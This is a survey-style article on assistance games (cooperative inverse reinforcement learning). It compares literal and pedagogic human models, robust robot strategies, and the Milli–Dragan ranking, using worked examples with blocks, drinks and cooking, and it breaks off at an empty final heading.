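# Robust strategies in assistance games when the human's behaviour model is uncertain

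## Assistance games and what the robot must assume about the human

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a machine that works for a person without knowing, at the start, what the person wants. The machine, conventionally called the robot, receives the same reward as the person. Only the person knows what produces that reward, so the robot has to infer it from what the person does. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gave the model its standard form, and many papers still call it by that name or the abbreviation CIRL. In plain inverse reinforcement learning, which is older, an algorithm observes someone's behaviour, assumes that the person acts well, and looks for a reward function that would explain the behaviour.

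The robot can infer what a person wants from their actions only if it assumes something about how wants lead to actions, and people vary a good deal in this. One person knows what she wants and acts on it consistently, another knows but sometimes makes mistakes, and a third does not yet know what he likes. Research on robust strategies concerns what the robot should do when nobody knows for certain which kind of person it is working for.

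### The game

The two players are the human, H, and the robot, R. The game consists of:

- a set of world states, which both players can see;
- a set of actions for H and another for R;
- a transition rule, which gives the probability of each next state once both have acted;
- a reward function, the same for both players, which depends on the state, the two actions and a hidden parameter θ;
- a prior probability distribution over starting states and values of θ, which both players know;
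- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which sets how much later rewards count.

θ is drawn at random before play begins, and only H sees it. In a kitchen, θ might stand for the dish H wants. In the 2016 version, the players then act simultaneously in each round, and each sees what the other did. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) has H move first, so R sees H's move before acting. In both versions, the aim is to find a pair of policies (rules for choosing actions) that maximizes the expected discounted sum of rewards.

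Because the payoff is common, R gets more reward when it serves the true θ, so it has a reason to learn θ without curiosity being built in as a separate goal. H also gets more reward when R knows θ, so H has a reason to teach, even if teaching reduces the immediate reward. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a person who efficiently makes a cup of coffee while the robot watches teaches it less well than one who explains the steps and shows it where the spare coffee is. An earlier model, which Fern and colleagues published in 2014, also had a helper work for someone with a hidden goal, but it treated the person as part of the environment and so could not represent a person deciding to teach.

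Even with a shared payoff, the two players must still work out how to coordinate. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a repeated game in which H's preference can change from round to round. Coordination is difficult in this game because the players start without a common language, and because each of H's actions both earns reward and sends a signal, so the action that earns the most may signal badly. The paper's algorithms overcome these difficulties with proven guarantees, provided that both players run them, which is a large assumption when one player is a person. The 2016 paper has a similar caveat that computing the best pair of policies does not solve the game, because no engineer can program H's half.

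An engineer can fix a guess about H's policy and compute R's best response, the strategy that earns the most against that policy. With H's policy fixed, the game becomes a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a planning problem for a single agent that cannot see part of the state. *AssistanceZero* (2025) uses this approach with a human model learned by imitation. One of its tests ran an assistant for 1,000 episodes with the same human model used in training. Such a test measures how well the assistant plays when its guess is right, but cannot show what happens when the guess is wrong.

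### How the robot reads an action

Suppose R has a prior belief b(θ) and sees H take action a in state s. Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

b′(θ) = π(a | s, θ) · b(θ) ÷ Σ π(a | s, θ′) · b(θ′)

The sum runs over every candidate value θ′. The term π(a | s, θ) is the probability that H would take action a if the reward parameter were θ. Statisticians call this the likelihood. In an assistance game it is the behaviour model, R's assumption about how H chooses, and R needs one to update its belief. Hadfield-Menell (2021) argues in *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* that a robot with unlimited data can learn how the physical environment responds to actions, but cannot learn the goal unless it assumes something about how goals and behaviour connect. Misspecification is a mismatch between the behaviour model R assumes and how H acts.

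A block-building example from Lazarski and Fernández Fisac shows how much the choice of model can matter. H and R are building one of two shapes. Two blocks are already stacked, and H places one more before R places the last. Shape A needs both new blocks at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. The team gains 1 point for each correct block and loses 1 for each wrong one. Suppose R initially assigns probability 0.2 to shape A (any value below one third gives the same result), and H puts a block at the side.

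R's interpretation of H's actions depends on whether it assumes H is literal or pedagogic, a distinction from *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019). A literal human acts only to do the task well, and a robot that assumes this is also called literal. A pedagogic human also chooses actions to inform the robot, and a robot that expects this is called pragmatic.

| | Shape A | Shape B |
|---|---|---|
| Belief before H moves | 0.2 | 0.8 |
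| Chance that a literal human plays the side | 1 | 0.5 |
| Literal robot's belief afterwards | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Chance that a pedagogic human plays the side | 1 | 0 |
| Pragmatic robot's belief afterwards | 1 | 0 |

The literal robot assumes that a person who wants shape A must place a block at the side, while a person who wants shape B could start with either move and so places it at the side half the time. Its belief in shape A rises to 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.4), or one third. That is still less than half, so R puts its own block on top and completes shape B. The pragmatic robot assumes that a person who wanted shape B would have placed the block on top, since that move rules out shape A at once. A block at the side therefore makes R certain that the person wants shape A, and R adds its own block at the side.

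Both robots do the arithmetic correctly, and which of them is mistaken depends on H. With these numbers, the literal robot builds the wrong shape in 20% of games with a pedagogic human, when the human wants shape A. The pragmatic robot builds the wrong shape in 40% of games with a literal human, when the human wants shape B and happens to start at the side. The literal robot also fails in 20% of games with the literal human it assumes, because no move by a human who wants shape A is strong enough evidence to change the robot's conclusion.

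### Humans who know what they want

Behaviour models fall into two groups, according to what H knows. An expert human knows θ from the start. The usual expert models are these:

- Optimal: take an action with the highest expected value under θ.
- ε-optimal: take the best action with probability 1 − ε, and a random one with probability ε.
- Boltzmann-rational: take each action with probability proportional to exp(β × value).
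- Pedagogic: count, as part of an action's value, what it will lead R to believe and do.

Most Bayesian work on inverse reinforcement learning uses the Boltzmann rule. Its parameter β measures how reliably H picks good actions. At β = 0 all actions are equally likely, and as β grows the probability concentrates on the best one. With two actions worth 1 and 0, H takes the better one 73% of the time at β = 1 and more than 99% of the time at β = 5. The rule makes serious mistakes less likely than minor ones, whereas an ε-optimal human is equally likely to make either.

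Pedagogic behaviour is compatible with noise. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac use the exponential formula of Boltzmann rationality for both of their humans and change only the value that goes into it. The literal human uses the value of the action to someone working alone, while the pedagogic human uses the value of the action together with the reply it will draw from a literal robot. Assuming Boltzmann rationality therefore doesn't determine whether H is teaching.

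### Humans who are still finding out

A learning human does not know θ at first and learns it from rewards. Strictly, this falls outside the 2016 definition, in which H sees θ before the first move. The simplest setting with a learning human is the multi-armed bandit. In each round, a player chooses one of several arms and receives a random reward from that arm's distribution. The player does not know the arms' average rewards and learns about an arm only by choosing it.

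Regret is the reward lost by not having made the best choice from the start. If M is the average reward of the best arm, μₖ the average of arm k, and Nₖ the number of times the player has pulled arm k, then

regret = Σ (M − μₖ) · Nₖ

with the sum running over all arms. Where the best arm pays 0.7 on average and another pays 0.5, each pull of the second adds 0.2. Some regret is unavoidable, since the player has to try the arms to compare them, and even the best strategies have expected regret that grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds. A strategy is consistent if its average regret per round tends to zero as the rounds go on.

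Ananthakrishnan and colleagues use a stricter measure for their repeated game, which they call assistance regret. It compares the team's reward with that of the best fixed pair of policies in hindsight, one for each player. Because finding that pair is computationally hard, their efficient algorithms aim for a fraction 1 − 1/e of its reward, about 63%. They prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction unless a standard conjecture in complexity theory is false.

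The common learner models, stated for a bandit, run from the naive to the ideal:

- Greedy: choose the arm with the highest average reward so far.
- ε-greedy: do the same with probability 1 − ε, and choose at random with probability ε.
- Win-stay-lose-shift, for rewards of 0 or 1: repeat the last arm if it paid 1, and otherwise switch to another at random.
- Thompson sampling: keep a probability distribution for each arm's average, draw one value from each, and choose the arm with the highest draw.
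- Upper credible limit: score each arm by an optimistic estimate of its average, more generous where evidence is thin, and favour high scores with some noise.
- Gittins index: make the choice that maximises expected discounted reward over an endless run, given the evidence so far.

Several of these are poor strategies for a person alone. Under win-stay-lose-shift on the two arms with mean rewards of 0.7 and 0.5, H leaves the better arm after 30% of pulls and the worse arm after 50%, so in the long run H spends three rounds in eight on the worse arm. The average loss stays at 0.075 a round, so the strategy is inconsistent. A greedy human can also fail, by dropping a good arm after one unlucky pull and never going back to it.

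Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, put a robot between such a learner and the machine. Each round has three steps:

1. H suggests an arm, on the basis of past pulls and their rewards.
2. R sees the suggestion and decides which arm to pull, the same one or another.
3. H sees which arm R pulled and what it paid. R never sees the reward.

R chooses every arm, but only H sees the rewards. R sees only the record of suggestions and pulls, and to learn from it, R needs a model of how H turns rewards into suggestions. Chan and colleagues also tried two variants, one in which the players take turns pulling arms and one in which R decides each round whether to pull an arm itself or let H pull one.

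### Coffee or tea

A small example in Hadfield-Menell's thesis shows why a learner needs different help from an expert. Every morning H drinks either coffee or tea. One is worth 1 to H and the other 0, and initially each is equally likely to be the good one. Making the drink reduces H's reward by 0.1. R can make a drink before H wakes, which avoids this reduction, or leave H to make one.

If H already knows which drink is the good one, R should wait for one day, see what H makes, and make the same thing every day after that. H then gets 1 a day.

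Suppose instead that H does not know their own preference, and R follows the same plan. On the first day H picks at random. R takes the pick for a preference and serves that drink from then on. The drink has a 50% chance of being the one H likes, so the expected reward is 0.5 a day. H would do better with no robot, because after one taste H would know which drink to make and could make it every day, for a reward of 0.9 a day. The best plan for R is to make a drink on the first day, so that H learns which one they like, and to let H make one on the second, so that R learns it from H's choice. From the third day R serves that drink, and H gets 1 a day.

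Over 30 days, the best plan totals 29.4, H alone totals 26.5, and the plan that suits an expert totals 14.9. Nearly all of the last plan's shortfall comes from the robot acting one day too early. It copies the one choice that carries no information, and H, who has since learned more, never gets to choose again. A robot that did nothing for two days and then copied H would reach 29.3.

Patience does not always help, though. In a second version of the example, making a drink carries no penalty, and H is a greedy learner who initially expects −1 from either drink. The first drink turns out to be worth 0 or 1. Both are better than −1, so H keeps choosing it and never tries the other. Half the time, H therefore gets 0 every day from then on. R could watch for years without learning H's preference, because H's choices reflect only which drink H happened to try first. To be useful, R has to serve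 H both drinks, and only then can it learn from H's choices.

### Three meanings of "robust"

A robot that will meet an unknown human should do well even if its model of the human's behaviour is wrong. "Do well" can mean at least three things, and the literature calls all of them "robust".

One meaning of robustness is good performance on average over the humans R might meet. An experiment by Chan and colleagues gives figures for this, using a bandit with four arms, rewards of 0 or 1, and 50 rounds. They trained one robot for each of six human models (the ε-optimal expert and all the learners listed above except the plain greedy one), then paired every robot with every human and compared the team's reward with what the human earned alone. The humans were simulated, so the figures are only weak evidence about real people. With equal weight on all six, the robot trained for ε-optimal humans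 lowers the total reward by 0.81 on average, and the robot trained for Gittins-index humans lowers it by 1.15. The first is therefore more robust by this measure.

Robustness can also mean good performance in the worst case, and by that measure the ranking of the same two robots reverses. The robot trained for ε-optimal humans loses 3.95 with its worst partner, the ε-greedy human, while the Gittins-trained robot never loses more than 3.09. A third robot, trained for ε-greedy humans, beats both on average and in the worst case, with an average gain of 0.72 and a maximum loss of 1.09. But each of the six robots leaves at least one kind of human worse off than they would be with no robot.

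Both measures require a choice beforehand. An average needs weights, which amount to a prior over kinds of people, while a worst case needs a boundary around the set of people to consider, and a small change to that boundary can matter a great deal. Hadfield-Menell points out that a human who plays win-stay-lose-shift and one who plays the reverse, win-shift-lose-stay, give R the same amount of information in opposite codes. When the human repeats a suggestion, R should conclude that the last arm succeeded in the first case and failed in the second. If the set includes both people, a robot that has learned to read one perfectly will do terribly with the other.

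The last meaning is eventual optimality for a whole class of humans, which requires a single strategy for R that makes the team consistent whichever member of the class H is. Chan and colleagues prove a guarantee of this kind for noisily greedy humans, who suggest the arm with the highest average reward so far strictly more often than any other arm. The guarantee needs no weights, and R need not work out which member of the class H is. But consistency concerns only the long run, so a consistent team can still pull the wrong arm for the first thousand rounds.

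## The view that human and robot should rely on deliberate teaching

Teaching can make a robot useful sooner, which matters to a person who needs help today and can't wait a thousand rounds. If H picks actions that make θ obvious, and R expects H to do so, R may learn θ from one or two actions. Researchers who take this view solve the assistance game for both players at once, looking for a pair of strategies in which each is the best response to the other. Hadfield-Menell calls such a pair a pedagogic equilibrium.

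### Why a human would teach

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a game about office supplies to argue for teaching. The human, H, first makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple. The robot, R, watches, then makes either 50 of each or 90 of one kind. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, and R initially considers every θ from 0 to 1 equally likely.

Suppose R assumes that H is an expert who makes whatever is worth most at the time. If θ is 0.49, an expert makes two staples, worth 1.02. R concludes that H prefers staples and makes 90 more, for a total of 46.92. If H instead makes one of each, they are worth 1.00, but R responds with 50 of each and the total is 51. H ends up 4.08 better off by giving up 0.02 at the start.

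An expert would make one of each only if θ were exactly 0.5. H's best response to this robot is to make one of each whenever θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, roughly 0.45 to 0.55. So once a robot relies on the assumption of expert behaviour, a person who understands the robot does better by violating it. This is the best argument for the view, because it applies even to a designer who has no interest in teaching. A literal robot's model of people may stop being true once they learn how the robot works.

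In a larger simulation by the same researchers, H steered around a grid while R watched, and R then started from a random square and acted alone. An expert went straight to the most rewarding spot and stayed there, so R learned little about the rest of the map. A teaching human visited each area of high reward. When the reward depended on three features of the map, R's regret over 500 random reward functions was 11.3 after expert demonstrations and 0.2 after teaching. With ten features, it was 16.1 after expert demonstrations and 4.3 after teaching. R ran the same literal algorithm throughout, so H's teaching produced these gains without R expecting it.

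In two experiments in *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016), real people also demonstrated a task differently when they meant to teach it than when they were simply doing it. Standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithms, which are literal learners, again learned more from the teaching demonstrations.

### Sandwich or soup

On this view, R should also expect to be taught, because it can then draw conclusions that a literal robot cannot. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a cooking game. H wants either a sandwich (one meat, two bread) or soup (one meat, one bread, two tomatoes), and R initially considers them equally likely. In each round, each player prepares one unit of an ingredient or waits. The team earns 1 for the right meal and 0 otherwise,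 and H cannot name the meal.

Both meals need meat, so R starts with that. Suppose H makes bread in the same round. A literal robot assumes that H chose at random among the ingredients the meal requires, so that H would choose bread half the time if H wanted a sandwich and a third of the time if H wanted soup. By Bayes' rule, R's belief in the sandwich rises from 1/2 to (1/2) ÷ (1/2 + 1/3), which is 3/5, so R still has to guess.

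A pragmatic robot assumes that someone who wanted soup would have prepared tomatoes, since only soup needs them. If the person prepares bread instead, the robot is certain after one round that they want a sandwich. In Hadfield-Menell's version of the example, this convention guarantees the right meal in two rounds, while a literal human-robot pair may need three.

*Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) gives an example that compares a pragmatic robot with a literal one. H behaves identically with both, so any difference comes from how R interprets H. H wants soup, but R initially believes that H wants salad. On the second turn, H waits. The pragmatic robot reasons that someone who wanted salad would have added spinach, and switches to soup. The literal robot sees the same moves but never infers that H wants soup.

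Fisac and colleagues then compared two matched pairs in a game with four recipes: a literal human with a literal robot, and a pedagogic human with a pragmatic robot. With a Boltzmann-rational human at β = 5, the literal pair cooked the right meal 46% of the time and the teaching pair 97%. At β = 1, the figures were 24% and 29%, because the human is too erratic to teach much, whatever R expects.

A matched pair also needs a shared convention, and more than one may work. When Malik and colleagues computed the optimal pair for the sandwich-or-soup game, H signalled soup by making tomatoes and a sandwich by waiting. Waiting would waste a turn for someone cooking alone. Here it loses no time, because R has already made the meat and each player can make one of the two slices of bread in the next round. So either making bread or waiting can mean "sandwich", as long as both players agree on which.

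Fisac and colleagues give a starker example, in which H presses a red or a blue button to ask for a red or a blue object. Pressing blue for the red object works if R interprets it that way. People tend to settle on the obvious pairing, but the reverse pairing is also an equilibrium. Hadfield-Menell proves that two strategies can be in equilibrium, each a best response to the other, and still earn less reward than another pair would.

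### Computing a matched pair

Finding the best pair of strategies looks very difficult because H's best action depends on how R will interpret it, which depends on what R thinks H would do, and so on. In general, when two cooperating players have different information, the known planning algorithms take doubly exponential time. An assistance game is easier because H's only private information is θ.

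Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this fact to turn the game into a POMDP, the single-agent planning problem with a partly hidden state. They imagine a coordinator who sees everything that both players see, but not θ. In each round, the coordinator picks an action for R and a rule for H that assigns an action to every possible value of θ. H then takes the action the rule assigns to the true θ. The hidden state consists of the world state and θ, and the coordinator only needs to remember R's current belief from the past.

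The drawback is the number of rules, which is |A_H|^|Θ| if H has |A_H| actions and θ has |Θ| possible values. The coordinator therefore has |A_H|^|Θ| × |A_R| options in each round. In the sandwich-or-soup game, that is 4² × 4 = 64 options. With ten recipes and the same ingredients, there would be more than four million.

Malik and colleagues found a way to avoid searching through the rules. A standard method for POMDPs, value iteration, starts at the last round and works backwards, building up plans for R. A plan σ consists of R's next action, a_R, and a further plan σ′ for each action that H might take in response. For every plan, the algorithm stores a value V_σ(s, θ) for each state and each θ. R cannot tell which of these values applies, because it does not know θ. H does know θ, so V_σ(s, θ) is exactly what H can expect if R follows the plan. The algorithm can therefore calculate H's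 best action directly:

Q(a_H) = Σ T(s′ | s, a_H, a_R) · V_σ′(s′, θ)

V_σ(s, θ) = r(s, θ) + γ · max Q(a_H)

T is the game's transition rule, the sum is over possible next states s′, and the maximum is over H's actions. The second line is a modified Bellman update, the step that computes this round's values from the next round's. It preserves the optimal solution and reduces the time and memory for each step by a factor on the order of |A_H|^|Θ|, because it searches only R's own actions.

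The modified method needs far less time and memory, even in tiny games. With two ingredients and three recipes, it took 0.11 seconds, compared with 395 for the ordinary method. The ordinary method ran out of memory at four recipes, while the modified one handled six recipes in about 0.3 seconds. The problem remains hard in general because the modification does not remove the worst-case difficulty of POMDPs.

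The update also allows for a human who makes mistakes. The algorithm averages Q(a_H) over H's actions, weighted by how likely H is to take each one, instead of taking the maximum. These probabilities need only depend on the Q values, as they do for Boltzmann-rational and ε-optimal humans. But Q takes R's later responses into account, so H must know what R will do next, even if H sometimes chooses carelessly. H must also know θ, so the update doesn't cover people who are still learning what they like.

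*AssistanceZero* tackles the largest assistance game solved so far, a Minecraft building game with more than 10^400 possible goals, where most earlier work had about ten or fewer. Real players needed fewer actions with its assistant than without. But the assistant and its human model are not a matched pair, because the model chooses actions from the current state and the goal alone, regardless of what R believes. The assistant is a best response to a builder who is not trying to teach, so its success provides little evidence about whether teaching works at that scale.

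### When the robot expects the wrong human

In the comparisons of matched pairs, R's model of H was correct. Malik and colleagues also tested incorrect models, in a cooking game with three ingredients and four recipes. They simulated pedagogic and literal humans, each in a perfectly rational and a Boltzmann-rational version. They computed a robot policy for each of the four humans and paired every robot with every human. The table gives the percentage of games in which each pair made the right meal.

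| Actual human | Robot expects pedagogic, rational | Robot expects pedagogic, Boltzmann | Robot expects literal, rational | Robot expects literal, Boltzmann | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic, rational | 100 | 100 | 100 | 75 | 94 |
| Pedagogic, Boltzmann | 96 | 97 | 97 | 75 | 91 |
| Literal, rational | 74 | 69 | 70 | 67 | 70 |
| Literal, Boltzmann | 36 | 41 | 38 | 48 | 41 |

Teams with a pedagogic human do far better than teams with a literal one, and noise lowers their average by only 2.5 percentage points, compared with 29. Malik and colleagues conclude that teaching makes the team more robust to human error, and the table supports this conclusion.

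The evidence that the robot should expect teaching is much weaker. The robot that expects a rational teacher averages 76.5% over the four humans, and the robot that expects a rational literal human averages 76.2%. The two robots differ by less than five points with each human. Nearly all the variation comes from how the human behaves, which an engineer does not control. On this evidence, training people to teach would help much more than changing what the robot expects.

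Most of these results have a wide ± figure in the original paper, such as 0.667 ± 0.47. Malik and colleagues do not define it, but it is close to √(p(1 − p)), the standard deviation of a single game that succeeds with probability p, which is 0.47 when p = 0.667. The figure therefore describes how much individual games vary. It is not a margin of error for the average, which would depend on the number of games, and the paper does not give that number. The results do show some noise, because no robot should beat the one designed for a rational literal human when playing with that human, yet it scores 70% and another robot scores 74%. Differences of a few points probably mean nothing, but the gap between 91% and 41% is much too large to dismiss as noise.

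A follow-up tested ten human policies, each in a pedagogic and a literal version. H was rational, Boltzmann-rational (β = 1 or 5), or ε-optimal (ε = 0.1 or 0.01), and in half the cases also had a bias towards waiting, worth an extra 0.25 per wait. This bias is worth testing because waiting can carry a message in this game, and an H who simply likes to wait could send that message by accident. Again, teams did much better when H taught, and H's errors then did less damage.

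The cooking game may understate the risk of a mismatch between how the human behaves and how the robot expects them to behave. Hadfield-Menell points out that a pedagogic human still has to get a meal made, so the robot's strategy works reasonably well even if the human is not teaching. In games where the human's actions only send information, a mismatch can be far worse.

Malik and colleagues also ran a pilot study with 12 people, ten of whom had a technical background. Each participant cooked with a pragmatic robot and a literal one, after the researchers had explained which one was designed to interpret their actions as teaching. Overall, the pragmatic robot's advantage was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). It did significantly better only in the hardest version, with five recipes, although 10 of the 12 participants preferred it. Many participants said they had behaved similarly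 with both robots. If so, the gain with five recipes came from how the pragmatic robot interpreted their actions. That would be evidence for pragmatic robots that the simulations do not provide, though it comes from only 12 people, who knew which robot was designed to be taught.

### Blocks and the literal robot's ceiling

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac make a stronger case for pragmatic interpretation. They identify games in which a literal robot can leave H with no way to get what they want, and in which a single round of reasoning about teaching solves the problem. Their example is the block-building game described earlier, in which shape A needs both new blocks at the side and shape B needs one at the side and one on top. The payoffs are:

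| H's block | R's block | Payoff if H wants A | Payoff if H wants B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side | Side | 2 | 0 |
| Side | Top | 0 | 2 |
| Top | Side | 0 | 2 |
| Top | Top | −2 | 0 |

Let b be R's initial belief that H wants shape A. As before, a literal robot expects a rational human to play the side always for A and half the time for B, so after that move its belief in A is

b ÷ (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b/(1 + b)

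This is an upper bound on R's belief. The belief will be lower if R assumes that H sometimes makes mistakes, and assuming a more rational H only brings it closer to the bound. The ambiguity remains because both moves are equally good for someone who wants B.

R builds A only if its belief in A, 2b/(1 + b), exceeds one half, which requires b to be greater than 1/3. Below that, a human who wants A has no move that would get it. R plays the top if H plays the side, and the side if H plays the top, so they complete shape B either way. This happens even though R has made no error in its calculations.

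The same thing can happen in other games. Suppose H has k optimal moves for their true goal, all of which are among the m optimal moves for a rival goal. The literal robot's belief in the true goal then cannot exceed mb ÷ (mb + k(1 − b)), which is always below 1.

### One round of reasoning

To get past the ceiling, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac build up a pragmatic robot from a short chain of imagined players:

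- H0 acts as if working alone, and chooses by the Boltzmann rule with rationality β^H.
- R1 assumes that H is H0. It updates its belief and replies by the Boltzmann rule with its own parameter, β^R.
- H2 predicts how R1 will reply to each move, and values the move by the payoff it expects from the two together.
- R3 assumes that H is H2, updates its belief, and makes the best reply. This is the robot that actually plays.

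Take b = 0.2 and β^R = 1. If H plays the side, R1's belief in A rises to 1/3. R1 still favours the top, but plays the side 34% of the time. If H plays the top, R1 becomes certain of B and plays the side 88% of the time. For H2, the expected payoffs are:

| | H2 plays the side | H2 plays the top |
|---|---|---|
| H2 wants A | 0.68 | −0.24 |
| H2 wants B | 1.32 | 1.76 |

H2 therefore prefers the side for A and the top for B. The two moves were equally good for someone who wanted B and worked alone, but the top is better for B once H2 takes R1's reply into account. As β^H grows, R3 becomes certain of A when it sees a block at the side, for any b between 0 and 1.

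The difference comes from R1's mistakes. If R1 always played the reply it thought best, it would complete shape B after either move, and H2 would have no reason to prefer one over the other. Since R1 is noisy, even a small shift in its belief changes how often it plays each reply, and a sufficiently rational H2 takes advantage of that.

Starting from H0 also helps with the problem of conventions. Red and blue buttons have only the meaning the players give them, but a block at the side already fits shape A better than a block on top. The chain starts with what the moves would mean if someone made them while working alone, and makes that meaning more precise.

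The one-round theorem covers games that Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call action-separable. A game has to meet two conditions:

1. Every goal has its own set of best moves for H2, and no move is best for two goals.
2. These moves cost nothing. After any of them, the team can still earn as much as it would have if R had known θ from the start.

In such a game, H2 and R3 form an optimal pair as β^H and β^R grow without limit. H2 chooses a move that belongs only to the true goal, so R3 becomes certain of that goal and makes the best reply. By the second condition, the team then earns as much as a fully informed team would, and no pair of strategies can do better. Because the players share one payoff, neither can gain by switching to another strategy, and continuing to an H4 or an R5 is unnecessary.

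The block game meets both conditions. Playing side then side earns the maximum of 2 for shape A, and playing top then side earns the maximum of 2 for shape B. An algorithm can check the conditions in time proportional to |Θ| × |A_H| × |A_R|, so R can find out whether the theorem applies before relying on it.

### What the theorem asks of the human

The theorem assumes a perfectly rational human, and small lapses can matter a great deal. With b = 0.2 and β^R = 1, the paper's formulas imply that R3's belief in A passes one half only if β^H is above about 2.7. With b = 0.01, the threshold rises to about 270, because a human who wants B then gains only 0.017 by playing the top instead of the side, and R3 has to assume that the human reliably notices. No value of β^R brings this threshold below 250. So the guarantee holds for any b in the limit, but a human with ordinary lapses cannot correct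 a robot that starts out nearly certain of the wrong goal.

The conditions on the game are also restrictive. If one move has to identify the goal, H needs at least as many moves as there are goals. The Minecraft game has more than 20,000 actions, far fewer than its 10^400 goals. A builder there could still teach through partial signals over many moves, but Lazarski and Fernández Fisac leave such signals to future work. The office-supply game fails the second condition, because H gives up 0.02 to send the signal.

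Finally, H has to reason as H2 does. A pragmatic robot can build the wrong shape for a literal human, as in the earlier example, and *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* gives a proof that literal interpretation is safer when R is unsure which kind of human it has. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a pragmatic robot responds more to what people do, and so gives them more control over the outcome, whether or not its model is accurate. This is true in the block game, where H can obtain either shape whatever R believes at the start. But this control is useful only to someone who knows what R will infer from each move. If a literal human wants shape B but happens to start at the side, R will infer that they want shape A.

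## The view that the robot should take the human's actions at face value

A robot that expects people to teach it can mistake an ordinary action for a deliberate lesson. Smitha Milli and Anca Dragan argue in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* that an engineer who does not know whether people will try to teach the robot should build one that takes their actions at face value.

In their opening example, R knows that H may walk on the pavement and watches H to learn whether walking on the grass is also allowed. If it is, a literal human takes either route half the time, while a pedagogic human always crosses the grass to show that it is allowed. Suppose R initially considers both possibilities equally likely, then sees H keep to the pavement. The literal robot's belief that grass is allowed falls to one third, and the pragmatic robot's falls to zero. The literal robot has inferred too little if H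 is pedagogic. If H is literal, the pragmatic robot has inferred too much, because H keeps to the pavement half the time even when grass is allowed, and the robot then becomes certain that it is not.

### The ranking and its proof

Milli and Dragan prove that a pragmatic robot with a literal human never earns more than a literal robot with a pedagogic human, whatever the task. They call the literal human H0 and the literal robot R0. H1 is the pedagogic human, who teaches R0, and R1 is the pragmatic robot, which expects H1. (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac number the same four players H0, R1, H2 and R3.) U(H, R) is the team's expected payoff, which can be either reward or the accuracy of R's guess about θ. In any game where the two players share a payoff,

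U(H1, R1) ≥ U(H1, R0) ≥ U(H0, R0) ≥ U(H0, R1)

The proof needs one line for each inequality:

1. R1 is the best response to H1, so R0 cannot do better with H1.
2. H1 improves on H0 as a partner for R0, or at least does no worse.
3. R0 is the best response to H0, so R1 cannot do better with H0.

The proof assumes much more about R than about H. R has to respond optimally at each level, which requires an exact model of the human it expects. H can make any kind of mistake, as long as H's attempt to teach R0 does not backfire.

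The same proof works for any two adjacent levels, k and k + 1, so it also favours R1 over an R2 that expects even more elaborate teaching. But it does not cover a human two levels above the robot. Someone who has learned a pragmatic robot's conventions, such as waiting to ask for a sandwich, might do worse with a literal robot than someone who never tried to teach.

### What the ranking leaves open

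An engineer chooses the robot but not the human, so the useful comparisons are between robots paired with the same human. In the ranking, R1 does at least as well as R0 with a pedagogic human, but R0 does at least as well as R1 with a literal one.

If robustness means the worst case over these two humans, the ranking settles the matter in favour of the literal robot. R0 never earns less than U(H0, R0), and R1 can do no better than that with a literal human. If robustness means the average, the answer depends on how common teaching is. When H is pedagogic with probability q, the pragmatic robot earns more if

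q · [U(H1, R1) − U(H1, R0)] > (1 − q) · [U(H0, R0) − U(H0, R1)]

In the block-building game, suppose again that R assigns probability 0.2 to shape A, which needs both new blocks at the side, and that both kinds of human are perfectly rational. R0 completes shape B whatever H does. R1 completes shape A if H places a block at the side and shape B if H places it on top.

| Team | Payoff if H wants A | Payoff if H wants B | Expected payoff |
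|---|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic human, pragmatic robot | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Pedagogic human, literal robot | 0 | 2 | 1.6 |
| Literal human, literal robot | 0 | 2 | 1.6 |
| Literal human, pragmatic robot | 2 | 1 | 1.2 |

The 1 in the last row is the average for a literal human who wants shape B, who gets 2 after starting on top and 0 after starting at the side. Over both kinds of human, the pragmatic robot's average reward is 2q + 1.2(1 − q), or 1.2 + 0.8q, and the literal robot's is 1.6. The two are equal at q = 0.5, when half of all humans are pedagogic.

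A robot that weighted both models by q would gain nothing in this game. It would reply as the pragmatic robot does when q is above one half and as the literal robot does when q is below one half.

The break-even point depends heavily on R's initial belief b in shape A. For b below 1/3, it is (1 − 3b)/(1 − b), which is about 14% at b = 0.3 and 98% at b = 0.01. Above 1/3, the two robots make the same moves. When R strongly expects shape B, a block at the side is more likely to be a literal human's arbitrary choice than a request for shape A, unless nearly everyone teaches.

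The ranking also does not show that a literal robot loses less by being wrong about the human. At b = 0.3, a robot loses 0.6 by treating a pedagogic human as literal, but only 0.1 by treating a literal human as pedagogic. The ranking still holds because it compares the total payoffs of two different teams, and those payoffs differ partly because one team has a more helpful human.

### Whether responsiveness answers the ranking

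Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a pragmatic robot gives people more control even if its model is wrong. This is compatible with the proof, because they are questioning whether average payoff is the right thing to measure. The block game shows why that is a fair question.

The literal robot, R0, would still earn 1.6 if it never updated its belief, and people who want shape A always get 0 from it. With the pragmatic robot, the worst-off people are literal humans who want shape B, and they average 1. So if the worst case covers H's goals as well as behaviour, the pragmatic robot is safer in this game. The ranking does not reflect this because U averages over goals.

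The reply is also stronger when a person uses the robot repeatedly. Someone who wanted shape B but got shape A from the pragmatic robot can start on top from then on and get shape B every time. Someone who wants shape A has no such remedy with the literal robot.

But this works only if people notice the mistake and work out which action caused it, and it doesn't help the first time they use the robot. So the reply is a good reason to prefer pragmatic robots only where people can learn to steer them. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac did not test how people behave with either kind of robot.

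### Demonstrations by real people

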